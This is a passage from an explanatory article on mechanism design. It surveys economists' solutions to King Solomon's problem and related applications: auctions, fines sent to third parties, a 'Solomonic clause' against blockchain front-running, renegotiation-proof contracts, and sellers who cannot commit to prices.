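The two designs also differ in what Solomon must carry out. After a double claim, Olszewski's rules require him to take the child away from both women. He would surely rather draw lots, and if the women expected that, both would claim, just as they would if they knew he would never use the sword. This threat is milder than the sword, but it would still deprive the child of his mother. After a double claim under Mihara's rules, the mother gets her son but pays 50, and the impostor pays 10. Solomon may want to refund the mother's money, but if she expected not to pay the price, her bid would mean nothing. If he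 refunded the fees, the impostor would have nothing to lose by claiming, and the mother would always have to pay 40. Mihara's rules also leave the child with nobody if both women yield, but Solomon could draw lots in that case without changing either woman's best choice.

Mihara suggests using such an auction where selling the object would be tolerable but unpopular, as with parking spaces at some universities. If someone makes a mistaken claim, the space still goes to the person who values it most, who merely has to pay for it. Of the designs so far, this one has the off-path outcome that a designer could most easily accept.

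Olszewski's payments also give the women a reason to collude. Suppose both yield, bid their true values and receive 90 each, and the impostor has promised the mother 20 for cooperating. The mother ends up with 110 instead of 100 and the impostor with 70 instead of 0, and Solomon pays for both gains. Mihara notes that they could make any profit they liked by inflating the winning bid, although Solomon might then refuse to pay. Under Mihara's own rules, the women never receive money from Solomon, so together they cannot get more than the 100 they have when the mother takes the child for nothing.

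A fixed fee fails if the two values might be very close, because it could exceed the mother's gain from the auction. Qin and Yang (2009), in *Make a guess*, avoid this with a fee that depends on the gap. If both women claim the child, each submits a bid and a guess of the other's bid, and pays a fraction of the error in her guess, say a tenth. The mother can guess 100, her own value. If the impostor bids 40, the mother's guess is off by 60 and she pays 6, but she gains 60 by buying for 40 a child worth 100 to her. With this guess, her fee is a tenth of her gain, however small the gap. The impostor cannot win the auction, and unless she knows the mother's value exactly, she expects to pay for a wrong guess. If she thinks it is equally likely to be 80 or 120, her best guess is off by 20 and costs her 2. For an impostor who does know the value, Qin and Yang add a more complicated fee that she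 cannot reduce to zero. If the impostor unexpectedly claims the child, Solomon again has to take money from the mother but never has to pay any out. The impostor must care about small losses, though, because her expected loss may be very small.

### What if the mother cannot pay more?

All these designs find the woman who would pay most, but Solomon wants to find the mother. Artemov objects that nothing in the biblical story implies that they are the same person, since the impostor may be just as eager to have the child. She may even be willing to pay more out of malice. Suppose the child is worth 100 to the impostor and 40 to the mother. Under Glazer and Ma's rules, the mother then yields and the impostor gets the child. Nobody pays anything, just as when the rules work, so Solomon cannot detect the mistake. A research council that used such rules would have the same problem if the applicants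 who would pay most for a grant were not those who would do the best work with it.

The mother may value the child more but be unable to pay. Suppose he is worth 100 to her, but she has only 30. Under Glazer and Ma's rules, she still gets him if she speaks first, because the impostor will not pay 70. If she speaks second, she cannot pay 70, so the impostor claims and keeps him. Under Mihara's rules, she can bid at most 20 after paying the fee of 10. The impostor would outbid her and profit by 10, so the mother does better not to claim, and she loses her son although neither woman pays anything.

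A relative could solve this by promising to lend the mother enough money, as long as the impostor believed the promise. The relative would never have to make the loan. Under Olszewski's rules, Solomon pays the winner an amount equal to the price she owes, so a poor mother needs only 10 if he settles both payments at once. But the winner's bid therefore costs her nothing, which is why the women could use inflated bids to take so much money from him.

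### Delay instead of money

Artemov replaces the payments with delay, assuming that a mother who cannot have her son still wants him out of the king's custody quickly, while an impostor wants the other woman to wait as long as possible. Each woman names the mother twice and writes down a number. If all four answers agree, the woman they name gets the child after a short delay, say one day. If only the other woman's second answer differs, the delay falls to half a day. If only the second answer of the woman getting the child differs, it rises to two days.

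Suppose Beth is the mother, but all four answers name Ann. Beth can change her second answer so that Ann gets the child half a day sooner. She wants this for the child's sake, so the false agreement is unstable. If Beth were the impostor, she would not want Ann to get the child sooner, so a truthful agreement is stable. If both women change their second answers, the one with the higher number gets the child at once, so no equilibrium includes such a disagreement.

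Artemov's mechanism avoids money, but it relies on a threat worse than Solomon's. If the women's first answers differ, the rules prescribe "death for all", and drawing lots instead would again invite false claims. Artemov argues that the women have little reason to renegotiate the outcome because it is never far from the desired one, which is true of the delays but not of the deaths. Artemov says that further assumptions about the women's preferences could make the "death for all" outcome unnecessary.

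### A judge who keeps his method to himself

Glazer and Rubinstein's judge relies on a difference between telling the truth and making something up, without using money or differences in what the claimants want. For example, two exam supervisors hear a student receive a whispered message. One dislikes the student and reports that the message was "α = 3". The other likes him and reports that it was only advice to start with the equation α + 1 = 4, which is on the exam. Neither supervisor has seen the questions. The hostile supervisor could have solved the equation and invented the answer, but the friendly one could hardly have guessed the equation from the answer. The judge should therefore believe the friendly supervisor.

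Sometimes the judge can create such an asymmetry. Suppose there are four possible states. Party 1 deserves the prize in states 1 and 2, and party 2 deserves it in states 3 and 4. The judge tells each party that he deserves the prize if the true state belongs to at least two of the sets on a list. Party 1's list is {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 4}, and party 2's is {1, 4}, {2, 3} and {3, 4}. Both descriptions are accurate, but the parties see only labels for the sets and have to ask which sets contain a given state.

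A party who does not deserve the prize starts from the true state and looks for one that would entitle him to it. In state 3, party 1 finds that only {1, 3} on his list contains 3. That leads him to try state 1, which is in two of his sets, so he claims that the state is 1. The same procedure produces these reports:

| True state | Party 1 reports | Party 2 reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
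| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |

Every row has a different pair of reports, so the judge always knows the true state. The only punishment he needs is to deny the prize to the party who lied. Glazer and Rubinstein claim no practical applications, and Rubinstein doubts that people cheat in exactly these ways.

The method fails if the parties know how the judge uses the table. In state 1, party 2 would normally claim that the state is 4 and lose. If he claims that it is 3 instead, the reports are 1 and 3, so the judge concludes that the state is 3 and gives him the prize. In state 3, party 1 can likewise win by reporting 2. The judge could try to work out a new table from these lies, but parties who understood it could adjust again. Because each party wants the prize just as much in every state, the judge, like Solomon, cannot reliably tell strategic parties apart with any table of reports.

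## Does sending the disputed prize to a third party make the threat credible?

With payments, the child can go to the wrong woman if the rival would pay more for him than his mother would. Gans and Holden therefore use each woman's preference about who gets the child if she cannot have him herself. They assume that the mother would rather he went to a third party, such as a foster family, than to a woman she knows to be a liar, and that the rival does not care. Under their rules, the threat is to send the child to the third party, and they say this removes the need for a non-credible threat such as killing him.

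### Two reports, a fine and a second chance

Solomon first picks one woman at random as the *proposer*. The other is the *responder*. The rules are then:

1. Both women name the mother at the same time.
2. If they name the same woman, she gets the child and nobody pays.
3. If they name different women, each pays a fine *F*, and the proposer names the mother again.
4. If the proposer now agrees with the responder, the woman they name gets the child, and the responder gets her fine back.
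5. If the proposer still disagrees, the child goes to the third party and nobody gets a refund.

This is a special case of the *simultaneous report mechanism*, which Chen, Holden and three other economists developed as a simpler relative of Moore and Repullo's mechanism.

Suppose the mother gets 10 if she keeps the child, 4 if a foster family has him and 0 if the rival has him. The rival gets 10 if she has him and 0 otherwise. The fine is 1.

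Suppose first that the mother is the proposer and both women have claimed the child. If the mother gives way, the rival gets him and the mother ends up with −1. If she insists, he goes to the foster family and she ends up with 3, so she insists. The rival then loses her fine and gets nothing. She would have done better to name the mother at the start and pay nothing.

If the rival is the proposer and both have claimed the child, the rival must pay her fine whatever she says next. She ends up with −1 whether she gives way, which leaves the child with his mother, or insists, which sends him to the foster family. Again she would have done better to name the mother at the start.

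The table covers every pair of first reports, assuming that the proposer then makes her best second report. The mother's payoff comes first.

| First reports | Mother is the proposer | Rival is the proposer |
|---|---|---|
| Both name the mother | 10, 0 | 10, 0 |
| Each names herself | 3, −1 | 3 or 10, −1 |
| Each names the other | 9, 0 | 0, 9 |
| Both name the rival | 0, 10 | 0, 10 |

In both columns the mother does better by naming herself, whatever the rival says. The rival expects this and names the mother too, since a payoff of 0 is better than −1. Truthful reporting is therefore the only subgame perfect equilibrium. The mother gets her son, nobody pays, and he is not sent to the foster family.

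The mother would rather see her son go to the foster family than to the rival, so she never gives in, and a false claim cannot win. The fine gives the rival a reason not to make one anyway. The threat of the sword could not keep the mother from giving in, because she would rather lose her son to the rival than see him killed.

Any fine above zero is enough if the rival is indifferent, so Solomon does not have to compare how much the two women value the child. Gans and Holden contrast this with bidding schemes that need large charges, and with a design by John Moore in which the worst outcome is the death of the child and both women. They doubt that even a despot could make such threats credible.

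But Solomon must be right about how the mother ranks the foster family. Suppose she would rather leave her son with the rival, whom she has lived with, than with strangers, and her payoff is −2 if the strangers have him. If she is the proposer, she now gives way in a dispute, so the rival can safely claim the child and win. We can't tell from the Bible which ranking is right, because the mother offered her son to the other woman only to save him from the sword.

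### A rival who wants the mother to lose

The rival's indifference is just as important, and the evidence for it is her reply, "divide it". Guha (2014), in *Reinterpreting King Solomon's Problem*, reads the reply as malice from a woman who does not want to raise the child but enjoys depriving his mother of him. Guha cites several experiments in which people were similarly spiteful. In one, two-thirds of the players paid to destroy other players' money.

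Suppose the rival still gets 10 from having the child, but also gains *m* whenever the mother does not have him. If the rival's false claim sends the child to the foster family, she now gets *m* − *F* instead of −*F*, so the fine must exceed *m* to deter her. Gans and Holden acknowledge that malice may require a larger fine.

The fine cannot be too large either, because the mother pays it as well. If she resists a rival who insists, she ends up with 4 − *F*, and if she names the rival at the start, she gets 0. She will resist only if the fine is below 4. The design therefore works only if

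> *m* < *F* < 4.

With *m* = 3, different fines have these effects:

| Fine | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 | The rival always claims the child, who goes to the foster family, and both women pay |
| 3.5 | Both women name the mother, and nobody pays |
| 5 | Both may name the mother, but there is a second equilibrium in which both name the rival |

If *m* is 4 or more, no fine works. Solomon cannot charge the rival a higher fine than the mother, because he does not know which woman is which. He also has to know roughly how the rival's malice compares, in money, with the mother's dislike of losing her son to the rival. Gans and Holden object that Guha's large fines bring back assumptions about the size of people's gains and losses, but their own design needs such assumptions too if the rival is malicious.

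Guha's mechanism has no foster family, and Solomon asks each woman only once. As under Mihara's rules, a lone claimant gets the child for free, and neither woman gets him if both yield. If both claim, Solomon executes them in the first version, but Guha replaces this with a fine. In another version, Solomon draws lots for the child and charges each woman half as much. Suppose the child is worth 10 to the mother and nothing to the rival, who out of malice values depriving the mother of him at 3. Solomon knows only that this malice is worth less than 4, so if both claim, he draws lots and charges each woman 2. The mother then expects 5 − 2 = 3 and the rival expects 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. The mother does better by claiming, whatever the rival does, so the rival expects her to claim and yields.

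The threat of a lottery is credible because Solomon would draw lots anyway if he could not tell the women apart. In this example, he could also draw lots when both yield without changing the result. However, this version depends on the rival not wanting the child for his own sake. If she does, Guha's rules pay both women when both yield. The payment must be more than the child could be worth to the rival, leaving aside her malice, but less than he could be worth to the mother. The mother must then value the child more, as in the designs based on payments. The extended rules also work when both women are malicious, provided Solomon knows an upper limit on how malicious either could be.

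### Would Solomon really send the child away?

Gans and Holden compare their threat with killing the child, and theirs is milder. But taking a child from his mother still harms both of them, and neither has done anything wrong. Gans and Holden do not ask whether a judge would carry out the threat after a dispute, so the argument that follows is an inference from their rules, not one of their results.

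When both women claim the child and the mother is the proposer, she insists. A rival who is the proposer might insist or give way, since she loses 1 in either case. In another application of their rules, Gans and Holden recommend breaking such ties with a further charge for insisting. With a charge of 0.5, the rival gives way, but the mother still insists, because she values her son going to a foster family 4 more than his going to the rival. Solomon therefore knows that a woman who insists is the mother. His rules still require him to give her son to strangers, although he would rather give him to her.

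If the women expect him to do that, either of them, as the proposer, would pay 1.5 in charges for a child worth 10 to her. The other woman would yield to avoid the fine, and the child would go to whichever woman Solomon happened to pick as the proposer. The same thing happens under Glazer and Ma's rules when the women expect a refund.

He must be fairly likely to carry out the threat, but he does not need to be certain to. Let *q* be the chance that he relents and gives the child to a woman who insists. If the rival is the proposer, she expects 10*q* − 1.5 from claiming the child and insisting, and 0 from honesty. She therefore claims the child if *q* exceeds 15 per cent.

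A higher charge for insisting would still work if the women doubted the threat more. If they think Solomon will relent half the time, insisting rather than giving way is worth 7 to the mother and 5 to the rival. A charge of 6 would then stop only the rival, as long as the initial fine was below 1. But to choose that charge, Solomon would have to know what each outcome was worth to each woman, which the design was supposed to make unnecessary. If the women are sure he will relent, no charge can stop only the rival, because insisting is then worth 10 to both.

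Solomon might willingly send the child to the foster family if the mother's rival is malicious, meaning that she would rather the foster family had the child than the mother. Such a rival also insists on her claim if keeping the child from the mother is worth more to her than the charge. Since both women then insist, Solomon learns nothing from their claims and thinks each equally likely to be the mother. He has no reason to relent if he believes that a good foster home is better for the child than an even chance of living with his kidnapper. Malice therefore calls for a larger fine but can make the foster family a more credible threat. A judge who would rather draw lots still needs a way to commit himself to the rules.

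### Copied claims on a blockchain

Gans and Holden's main application is a setting where a program carries out the rules instead of a judge. A *blockchain* is a public ledger that many computers maintain together, adding new entries in batches called blocks. A *smart contract* is a program on a blockchain that makes a payment when it receives the right message. For example, it might pay 100 to the first person who submits evidence that they did a certain job.

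The person who did the job broadcasts the evidence along with the address of a digital wallet. Anyone can read this message while it waits to be added to a block. A *front-runner*, usually an automated program, copies the evidence, substitutes its owner's address and offers a higher transaction fee so that its message is recorded first. The contract pays the front-runner because it identifies people only by the address they give.

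Suppose the job pays 100 and costs the worker 40, and the transaction fee is 1. Without copying, the worker earns 100 − 40 − 1 = 59. If one front-runner pays the same fee and has an even chance of coming first, the worker expects to earn 9. If both can bid for priority, the bidding uses up the payment, and the worker expects to lose the 40 spent on the job. Gans and Holden conclude that nobody would then do the job, however large the payment.

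Their remedy adds a "Solomonic clause" to the contract:

1. The contract collects claims for a fixed time after the first one enters the ledger.
2. If there is only one claim, the contract pays it.
3. If there are two, the contract picks one claimant at random and offers a chance to withdraw.
4. If that claimant withdraws, the other gets the payment. If not, the contract sends the money to a third party or *burns* it, which means sending it to an address from which nobody can recover it.

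The worker corresponds to the mother, and the transaction fee to the fine. Suppose the worker would lose 5, in annoyance or otherwise, if the front-runner got the payment, and 0 if nobody did. A worker who gets the chance to withdraw therefore insists. The front-runner can never win the payment and would lose the fee of 1 by copying the claim, so it does better not to copy it.

The worker's annoyance matters because a worker who did not care might withdraw, and copying would become profitable even if only a few did. A front-runner has an even chance of facing a worker who can choose whether to insist or withdraw. If workers with that choice withdrew more than 2 per cent of the time, copying would earn more than 1 on average. Gans and Holden point out that the worker can avoid the problem by including an instruction to insist in the original claim.

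They also considered burning the money whenever two claims arrive, which they call "mutually assured destruction". They prefer to offer a chance to withdraw, partly because they can then charge a second transaction fee for insisting, which gives the front-runner a definite reason to withdraw. The fee also means that someone who insists is probably the worker. A human judge would therefore want to pay that person, but a program that nobody can alter burns the money anyway.

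### Collusion, missing workers and sabotage

Several front-runners may act together. If there are eight claims and one front-runner withdraws, seven are left, and the rules must specify what happens next. Gans and Holden suggest picking a group of claimants at random. If anyone in the group insists, the contract burns the money. If they all withdraw, the contract drops them and picks about half of those who remain, and so on. The front-runners cannot win, because the worker is either picked and insists or is the last claimant left.

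That argument assumes the worker is among the claimants. If a network delay keeps the worker's message out of the ledger until after the deadline for claims, a lone front-runner collects the full 100. Gans and Holden say the rules still deter copying if such delays are rare enough. With a payment of 100 and a fee of 1, a lone front-runner would profit on average if the worker missed the deadline more than 1 per cent of the time. Allowing more time for claims reduces this risk but makes honest workers wait longer for their money.

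If the contract returned disputed money to the person who offered it, he could wait for the job to be done, submit a false claim himself to start a dispute, and get his money back. Gans and Holden therefore require the contract to burn the money or send it to a charity that anyone can verify.

A bounty that several people may honestly earn is harder to protect. Two honest claims would look like a dispute, and the contract might burn the reward. Gans and Holden suggest shortening the claim period so that two honest claims rarely arrive together. The contract then cannot split the reward or break ties by some other rule.

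None of these precautions stops someone who wants the worker to lose. Such a person can submit a copied claim and insist, which destroys a payment of 100 for little more than the transaction fees. Here, *m* exceeds *F*. This motive can be rational, as in Guha's example of firms that file patents mainly to stop competitors from developing products. Gans and Holden warn that attackers may want the contract to burn the money, and they advise choosing its destination with that in mind. But the worker loses the money wherever it goes. A larger deposit would deter more saboteurs, but honest claimants would also have to put it up.

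### When the third option is another try

The same rules might help a blockchain decide which entries to accept. In many blockchains, the computers that check entries, called nodes, must first put up a deposit, which makes them easy to fine. Gans and Holden (2022), in *Mechanism Design Approaches to Blockchain Consensus*, propose choosing two nodes at random and asking each for the next block. If the blocks match, the system adds the block and rewards one of the nodes, the proposer. If they differ, both nodes pay a fine and the proposer submits another block. If the proposer now agrees with the other node, the system accepts the block and refunds the other node. If they still disagree, the system discards the proposal and starts again with a new pair.

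A proposer who would profit from a false block has no reason to submit one to an honest partner. Once the partner disagrees, the proposer does best by switching to the true block, which earns the reward minus the fine, whereas submitting the true block at the start earns the whole reward. If the other node is dishonest, an honest proposer keeps to the true block, so the dishonest node is fined. The honest proposer is fined too, which Gans and Holden admit is harsh.

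The last resort here is much more credible than the foster family or the burned payment, because the system loses some time and then gets another chance to add the right block. Solomon cannot start over, and a worker whose payment has been burned does not get another.

This version is weaker against collusion, because two dishonest nodes in the same pair can agree on a false block. Suppose an attacker controls a share *s* of the nodes, the reward is *R* and a false block brings in an extra θ. If the attacker knows which node is the proposer before either reports, a single attempt pays when

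> *s* > (*R* + *F*) / (*R* + θ + *F*).

With a reward of 10, a fine of 10 and an extra gain of 20, the attacker needs more than half the nodes. Without the fine, a third would be enough. If all nodes have to submit their blocks before learning who will be the proposer, the required share rises to the square root of the original threshold, or about 71 per cent in the example with the fine. An attacker who can try repeatedly may do better. Each failed round between an honest and a dishonest node removes both, so an attacker with a majority could eventually eliminate all the honest nodes.

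### Later versions and use

In November 2022, Gans and Holden extended their solution to impersonation on Twitter and disputes over internet domain names. A December version, *A Solomonic Solution to Blockchain Front-Running* (Gans and Holden, 2022), leaves out the design for the child and keeps the one for smart contracts. They returned to the original problem in a 2025 article, "An ordinal solution to King Solomon's dilemma", which UNSW lists among Holden's *Select Publications*.

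The two economists published code for the contract and tried it on Ethereum, a large public blockchain. Their version allowed 60 seconds for claims. Because random choices are difficult to program on a blockchain, it offered the chance to withdraw to the claimant whose message entered the ledger last, who they reasoned was probably the worker, since front-runners pay to be early. These trials show that the rules can run as a program, but not that they deter front-runners who have real money at stake. There has been little sign of commercial use since.

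One reason may be that the clause deals with only a small part of the problem. Gans and Holden cite an estimate that front-runners had taken almost $1 billion since January 2020, but note that the vast majority came from exploiting price differences in trading, which their contract does not address. Front-running was still a concern in May 2026, when the Financial Times' *How some blockchains enable front-running* (2026) called on regulators to tackle it.

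*Commitment Against Front Running Attacks* (2023), by Andrea Canidio and Vincent Danos, proposes a competing solution that does not threaten to burn anything. Claimants send two messages. The first contains only a coded fingerprint of the claim. The second reveals the claim, and the contract checks it against the fingerprint. A front-runner can copy the evidence only after the second message, when it is too late to submit a fingerprint. This method works within a single contract, although Gans and Holden had argued that hiding messages would require changes to the whole blockchain.

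*Ledger-State Stigmergy* (2026) notes that hiding the claim takes two messages, which roughly doubles the transaction costs and adds a delay of at least one block. In some uses a participant can also cause trouble by never sending the second message, and the proposed remedy is a deposit that is forfeited if the message does not arrive. This penalizes someone who has visibly failed to act, whereas the Solomonic clause takes the payment from a worker who has done the job.

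## What happens if the terms can be rewritten after the reports are in?

Gans and Holden's smart contract can burn a disputed payment because nobody can alter the program. Most terms are easier to change. The people who signed a contract can replace it whenever they all agree, and a seller who has announced a price can usually announce a lower one. Participants who expect such changes will ignore the published punishment and respond to whatever they think will replace it.

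### A punishment that both parties want to escape

Maskin and Moore's *Implementation and Renegotiation* (1999) gives an example with three outcomes and two people, here called Hugo and Iris. Both will know which of two states has occurred, but the court that enforces their contract will not. They want outcome *a* in state 1 and outcome *b* in state 2.

| | Hugo, both states | Iris, state 1 | Iris, state 2 |
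|---|---|---|---|
| Best | *a* | *c* | *b* |
| Second | *c* | *a* | *a* |
| Worst | *b* | *b* | *c* |

If nobody can change the outcome afterwards, the contract can let Iris choose between *a* and *b*. She prefers *a* in state 1 and *b* in state 2. In state 1, *b* is her punishment for choosing wrongly.

But Hugo also ranks *b* last, so in state 1 they would both agree to exchange it for something else. If they would settle on *a*, the contract still works, because Iris ends up with *a* whatever she chooses. If they would settle on *c*, her favourite, she will choose *b* in order to get *c*.

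In that case, no other contract works either. Any contract must prescribe an outcome for when Hugo sends the message he would send in state 1 and Iris sends the one she would send in state 2. That outcome has to be *a*, because in state 1 both *b* and *c* would leave Iris with *c*, which would tempt her to send the wrong message. But then Hugo can send his state 1 message in state 2 and get *a*, his favourite, instead of *b*.

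Maskin and Moore describe the bargaining with a *renegotiation function*, *h*. If the contract prescribes outcome *x* in state θ, the parties end up with *h*(*x*, θ). They assume that both parties can predict this result, that it is efficient, and that it leaves neither worse off than *x*, since either could insist on *x*. One party might take the whole gain from bargaining, or the two might share it. These assumptions make the designer's task harder, because if the parties wasted some of the gain, the waste would help deter lies.

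### Why a contract cannot punish both parties

The designer now has to choose outcomes for what they will become. Let *x*(*r*, *s*) be the outcome the contract prescribes when party 1 acts as if the state were *r* and party 2 acts as if it were *s*. Maskin and Moore show that a contract between two parties can work only if such outcomes exist and, for every pair of states θ and θ′,

> *h*(*x*(θ, θ), θ) is an outcome the parties wanted in θ;
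>
> in θ, party 1 likes it at least as well as *h*(*x*(θ′, θ), θ);
>
> in θ, party 2 likes it at least as well as *h*(*x*(θ, θ′), θ).

As in the two-person mechanisms described earlier, a lie by either party can produce the same conflicting messages. *x*(θ′, θ) has to deter party 1 from lying in state θ and party 2 from lying in state θ′, so the court would like to hurt both.

Renegotiation often makes this impossible. If the parties care only about money and do not mind risk, their payoffs after efficient bargaining always add up to the full gain from trade. Economists call this a *linear frontier* because the possible pairs of payoffs form a straight line on a graph. Any punishment for one party therefore rewards the other by the same amount.

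For example, a seller can spend 3 to raise the value of a good to a buyer from 10 to 14. The good is worth nothing to the seller, and neither party can prove in court what she spent or what the good is worth. Without a contract, they split the gain from trade equally, so the price is 7 if she invests and 5 if she does not. The investment would add 4 in value at a cost of 3, but it would raise the price by only 2, so she does not invest.

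The parties might agree in advance on a price of 13 and let the buyer refuse delivery. He should accept only if the good is worth 14. But he can refuse even when it is worth 14 and bargain the price down to 7.

No contract between the two of them can do better. Any contract must prescribe an outcome for the case where the buyer acts as if the value were 10 and the seller acts as if it were 14. The payments it sets for that case do not depend on the true value. If it prescribes no sale, the parties will trade anyway, and the buyer will pay 7 more if the value is 14 and 5 more if it is 10. His total payment in that case therefore differs by at most 2 between the two states. When the value is 14, the buyer can bring about this outcome by acting as if it were 10, so he will not pay more than he would there. When the value is 10, the seller can bring it about by acting as if it were 14, so she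 will not accept less than she would receive there. The price can therefore rise by at most 2 when the value rises by 4. Maskin and Moore conclude that the seller can never recover more than fifty cents of each dollar of benefit she creates for the buyer.

Adding stages to the contract would not help. Maskin and Sjöström explain that when payoffs have a fixed total, each party gets the same payoff in every equilibrium, so a stricter test such as subgame perfection cannot eliminate any equilibrium payoffs.

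Maskin and Moore disagree about whether the parties could promise not to renegotiate. In separate work, Maskin and Jean Tirole argued that fully rational parties ought to be able to make such a promise, and Moore and Oliver Hart argued against them.

### Lotteries and outsiders

A lottery can hurt both parties if they both dislike risk. Suppose they have 100 to divide and each gets utility √*x* from an amount *x*. Tossing a coin for the whole amount gives each an expected utility of 5, the same as receiving 25 for certain. The toss is therefore as bad for them as losing half the money and splitting the rest equally, even though no money is lost. Once the coin has landed, they have nothing to renegotiate, because the winner will not give anything back.

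The toss must immediately follow the messages, or the parties will agree to share the money instead. Maskin and Moore show that, when the frontier is curved in this way, a multi-stage mechanism can implement many rules that would otherwise fail. The court must still be willing to gamble with the money of someone who may have told the truth.

Fines paid to an outsider work even if nobody dislikes risk. Moore and Repullo's mechanism already used such fines in the sale of a good worth 14 or 10 to the buyer. A challenged buyer paid a fine of 9 and could then buy the good for 12. If he refused, the seller paid 9 too. This version fails if the two can renegotiate. A buyer who values the good at 14 but reports 10 can refuse to pay 12 and buy it afterwards for 7. That leaves him with −2 after the fine, whereas buying at 12 would leave him with −7. He therefore refuses, and the seller also ends up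 with −2, so she would do better to accept the false report and sell for 10.

Lowering the second price from 12 to 6 repairs it:

| Buyer's response to a challenge | Buyer, if value is 14 | Buyer, if value is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the price of 6 | −1 | −5 |
| Refuses, then bargains | −2 | −4 |

A liar now accepts and an honest buyer refuses. The seller gets 15 from a correct challenge, −4 from a false one and 10 from not challenging, so she challenges only lies. The buyer therefore reports honestly. The fines survive renegotiation because someone now wants to keep them.

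In *Contracting with Third Parties*, Baliga and Sjöström (2009) generalize this remedy. In their example, an architect and a builder both know how much each contributed to a building, but no outsider can tell. The two report at the same time. If their reports differ, both pay a fine to a third party, who need not know anything about the building. If they agree that only one of them invested too little, that person pays the other. With large enough fines, both invest the efficient amount and tell the truth.

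The usual objection is that the third party might be corrupt. Suppose the fine is 10. The builder could contradict an honest architect, so that the third party receives 20, and the third party could secretly give the builder 15. They would each gain 5 at the architect's expense.

Baliga and Sjöström reply that the two conspirators would need a contract of their own, and would face the same problems as the original parties. Once the third party has the money, he can deny that the builder ever sent the false report. The second judge, who enforces the secret deal, did not see the original proceedings and cannot tell who is lying. The second judge could ask both conspirators, but they may answer in a way that reveals nothing. The third party would then pay the builder the same amount whatever the builder had reported, so the payment would give the builder no reason to lie. The original contract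 also prescribes the same trade after every combination of reports, so that the second judge cannot infer the reports from what the parties do.

This works well against a conspiracy that depends on a court to enforce it. It works less well if the builder and the third party trust each other, perhaps because they often work together, since they may then share the fine without a contract.

### A reserve price is a threat not to sell

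Sometimes the designer rewrites the terms without anyone else's agreement. A *reserve price* is the lowest price at which a seller says she will sell. If nobody offers that much, she is supposed to keep the object, even though someone else may value it more than she does. Liu, Mierendorff and colleagues (2019), in *Auctions with Limited Commitment*, note that sellers of art, houses and cars often offer an unsold object again at a lower price.

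Suppose a seller has one object that is worth nothing to her, and there is one buyer, whose value for it is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. She can post a price today and, if the buyer refuses, another price tomorrow. Both value a gain tomorrow half as much as the same gain today, so their *discount factor* is 0.5.

If she can commit, she posts a price *p* and promises not to lower it. She sells with probability 1 − *p*, so her expected profit is *p*(1 − *p*). The best price is 0.5, which gives her 0.25.

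If she cannot commit, we can work backwards:

1. If the buyer refuses today's price, she concludes that his value is below some cutoff *k*. Her best price tomorrow is then *k*/2.
2. A buyer with value *k* must be indifferent between buying today and waiting, so *k* − *p* = 0.5(*k* − *k*/2). Today's price is therefore 0.75*k*.
3. Her expected profit is (1 − *k*)(0.75*k*) + 0.5(*k*/2)², or 0.75*k* − 0.625*k*². This is highest when *k* is 0.6.

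She therefore asks 0.45 today and 0.30 tomorrow, and her profit falls to 0.225. If she still asked 0.5 today, a buyer with a value between 0.5 and 0.67 would wait for tomorrow's price of 0.33, and she would earn only 0.222.

The loss disappears at both extremes of patience. A buyer who cares only about today will not wait for a lower price. If tomorrow counts as much as today, the seller can wait and ask 0.5 tomorrow, when she will have no later chance to cut the price. In this example, her profit is lowest when the discount factor is two-thirds. Skreta (2013) finds a similar pattern in auctions, where the loss is greatest for intermediate discount factors and when there are few buyers.

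The loss is much larger if she has many chances to cut the price. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calculates that with 200 periods and a discount factor of 0.99, the same seller starts at a price of 0.115 and earns 0.058. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1972 that a monopolist who can revise her prices quickly enough loses her monopoly power completely.

Coase's argument has exceptions. Liu and colleagues describe one that Ausubel and Deneckere found. It arises when the number of periods is unlimited and the buyer may value the object no more than the seller does. A high price can then last because the buyer would take any unexpected cut as a sign that prices were about to collapse. The seller avoids such a cut because the collapse would leave her with almost nothing.

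*More Goods Means More Commitment* (Whitmeyer, 2026) finds another exception for a seller with many goods. Suppose each good is worth either 2 or 6 to the buyer, with equal probability. The seller cannot predict the value of any one good, but the value of 1,000 goods is likely to be close to 4,000. She can offer them all together for slightly less than that, and the buyer will probably accept. Whitmeyer proves that the seller's revenue per good approaches 4 if the number of goods grows fast enough compared with the players' patience. If she can revise her offer extremely often, revenue per good falls to 2, because the buyer loses almost nothing by waiting.

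### What should the seller let herself learn?

A seller who can commit can ask the buyer what the object is worth to him and promise how she will use the answer. If she cannot commit, a buyer who admits to a high value today and does not get the object will face a high price tomorrow, so answering honestly is risky. Doval and Skreta (2020), in *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, conclude that a mechanism must specify what the designer learns as well as who gets what.

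In Doval and Skreta's model, the designer keeps to today's mechanism but can choose another tomorrow. The buyer reports his value privately to the mechanism, which might be a trusted intermediary or a program. The mechanism then gives the designer a belief, meaning a probability for each possible value, and determines today's outcome based only on that belief. They prove that mechanisms of this form can reproduce every equilibrium that more complicated ones can produce.

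The designer can therefore look for the best mechanism that satisfies three conditions. The buyer must be willing to take part and report honestly. The designer's beliefs must be correct, given the original probabilities and how the mechanism produces them. Tomorrow's terms must be the best for the designer, given what she will believe then.

Suppose the buyer's value is 10 with probability 80 per cent and 4 with probability 20 per cent, and the discount factor is again 0.5. If the seller sells today to every buyer with a value of 10, she will know tomorrow that any remaining buyer has a value of 4 and will ask for 4. A buyer with a value of 10 could wait and gain 6 tomorrow, which is worth 3 today, so he will pay at most 7 now. On average, she earns 0.8 × 7 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 4 = 6.

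The mechanism can now ration the object by selling it for 10, with probability only five-sixths, to a buyer who reports a value of 10. If there is no sale, the seller learns only that, and she then thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the buyer's value is 10. Asking for 10 tomorrow would bring in 4 on average, as much as asking for 4, so she is willing to ask for 10. The buyer then has nothing to gain by waiting. The seller earns 6.67 today plus 0.67 from tomorrow, or 7.33 in all, compared with 8 if she could commit.

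The seller's threat to keep the price high is credible because she cannot see the buyer's reports. If she could, she would cut the price after a report of 4, so a buyer with a value of 10 would also report 4.

In this small example, a posted price of 10 could achieve the same result if buyers with a value of 10 chose at random, with the right probability, whether to buy today. The mechanism builds in that randomness. Doval and Skreta show that rationing sometimes earns more than posted prices when the buyer can have any value in a range. Skreta had earlier found that posted prices were best among a narrower set of mechanisms.

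### Redesigns that survive redesign

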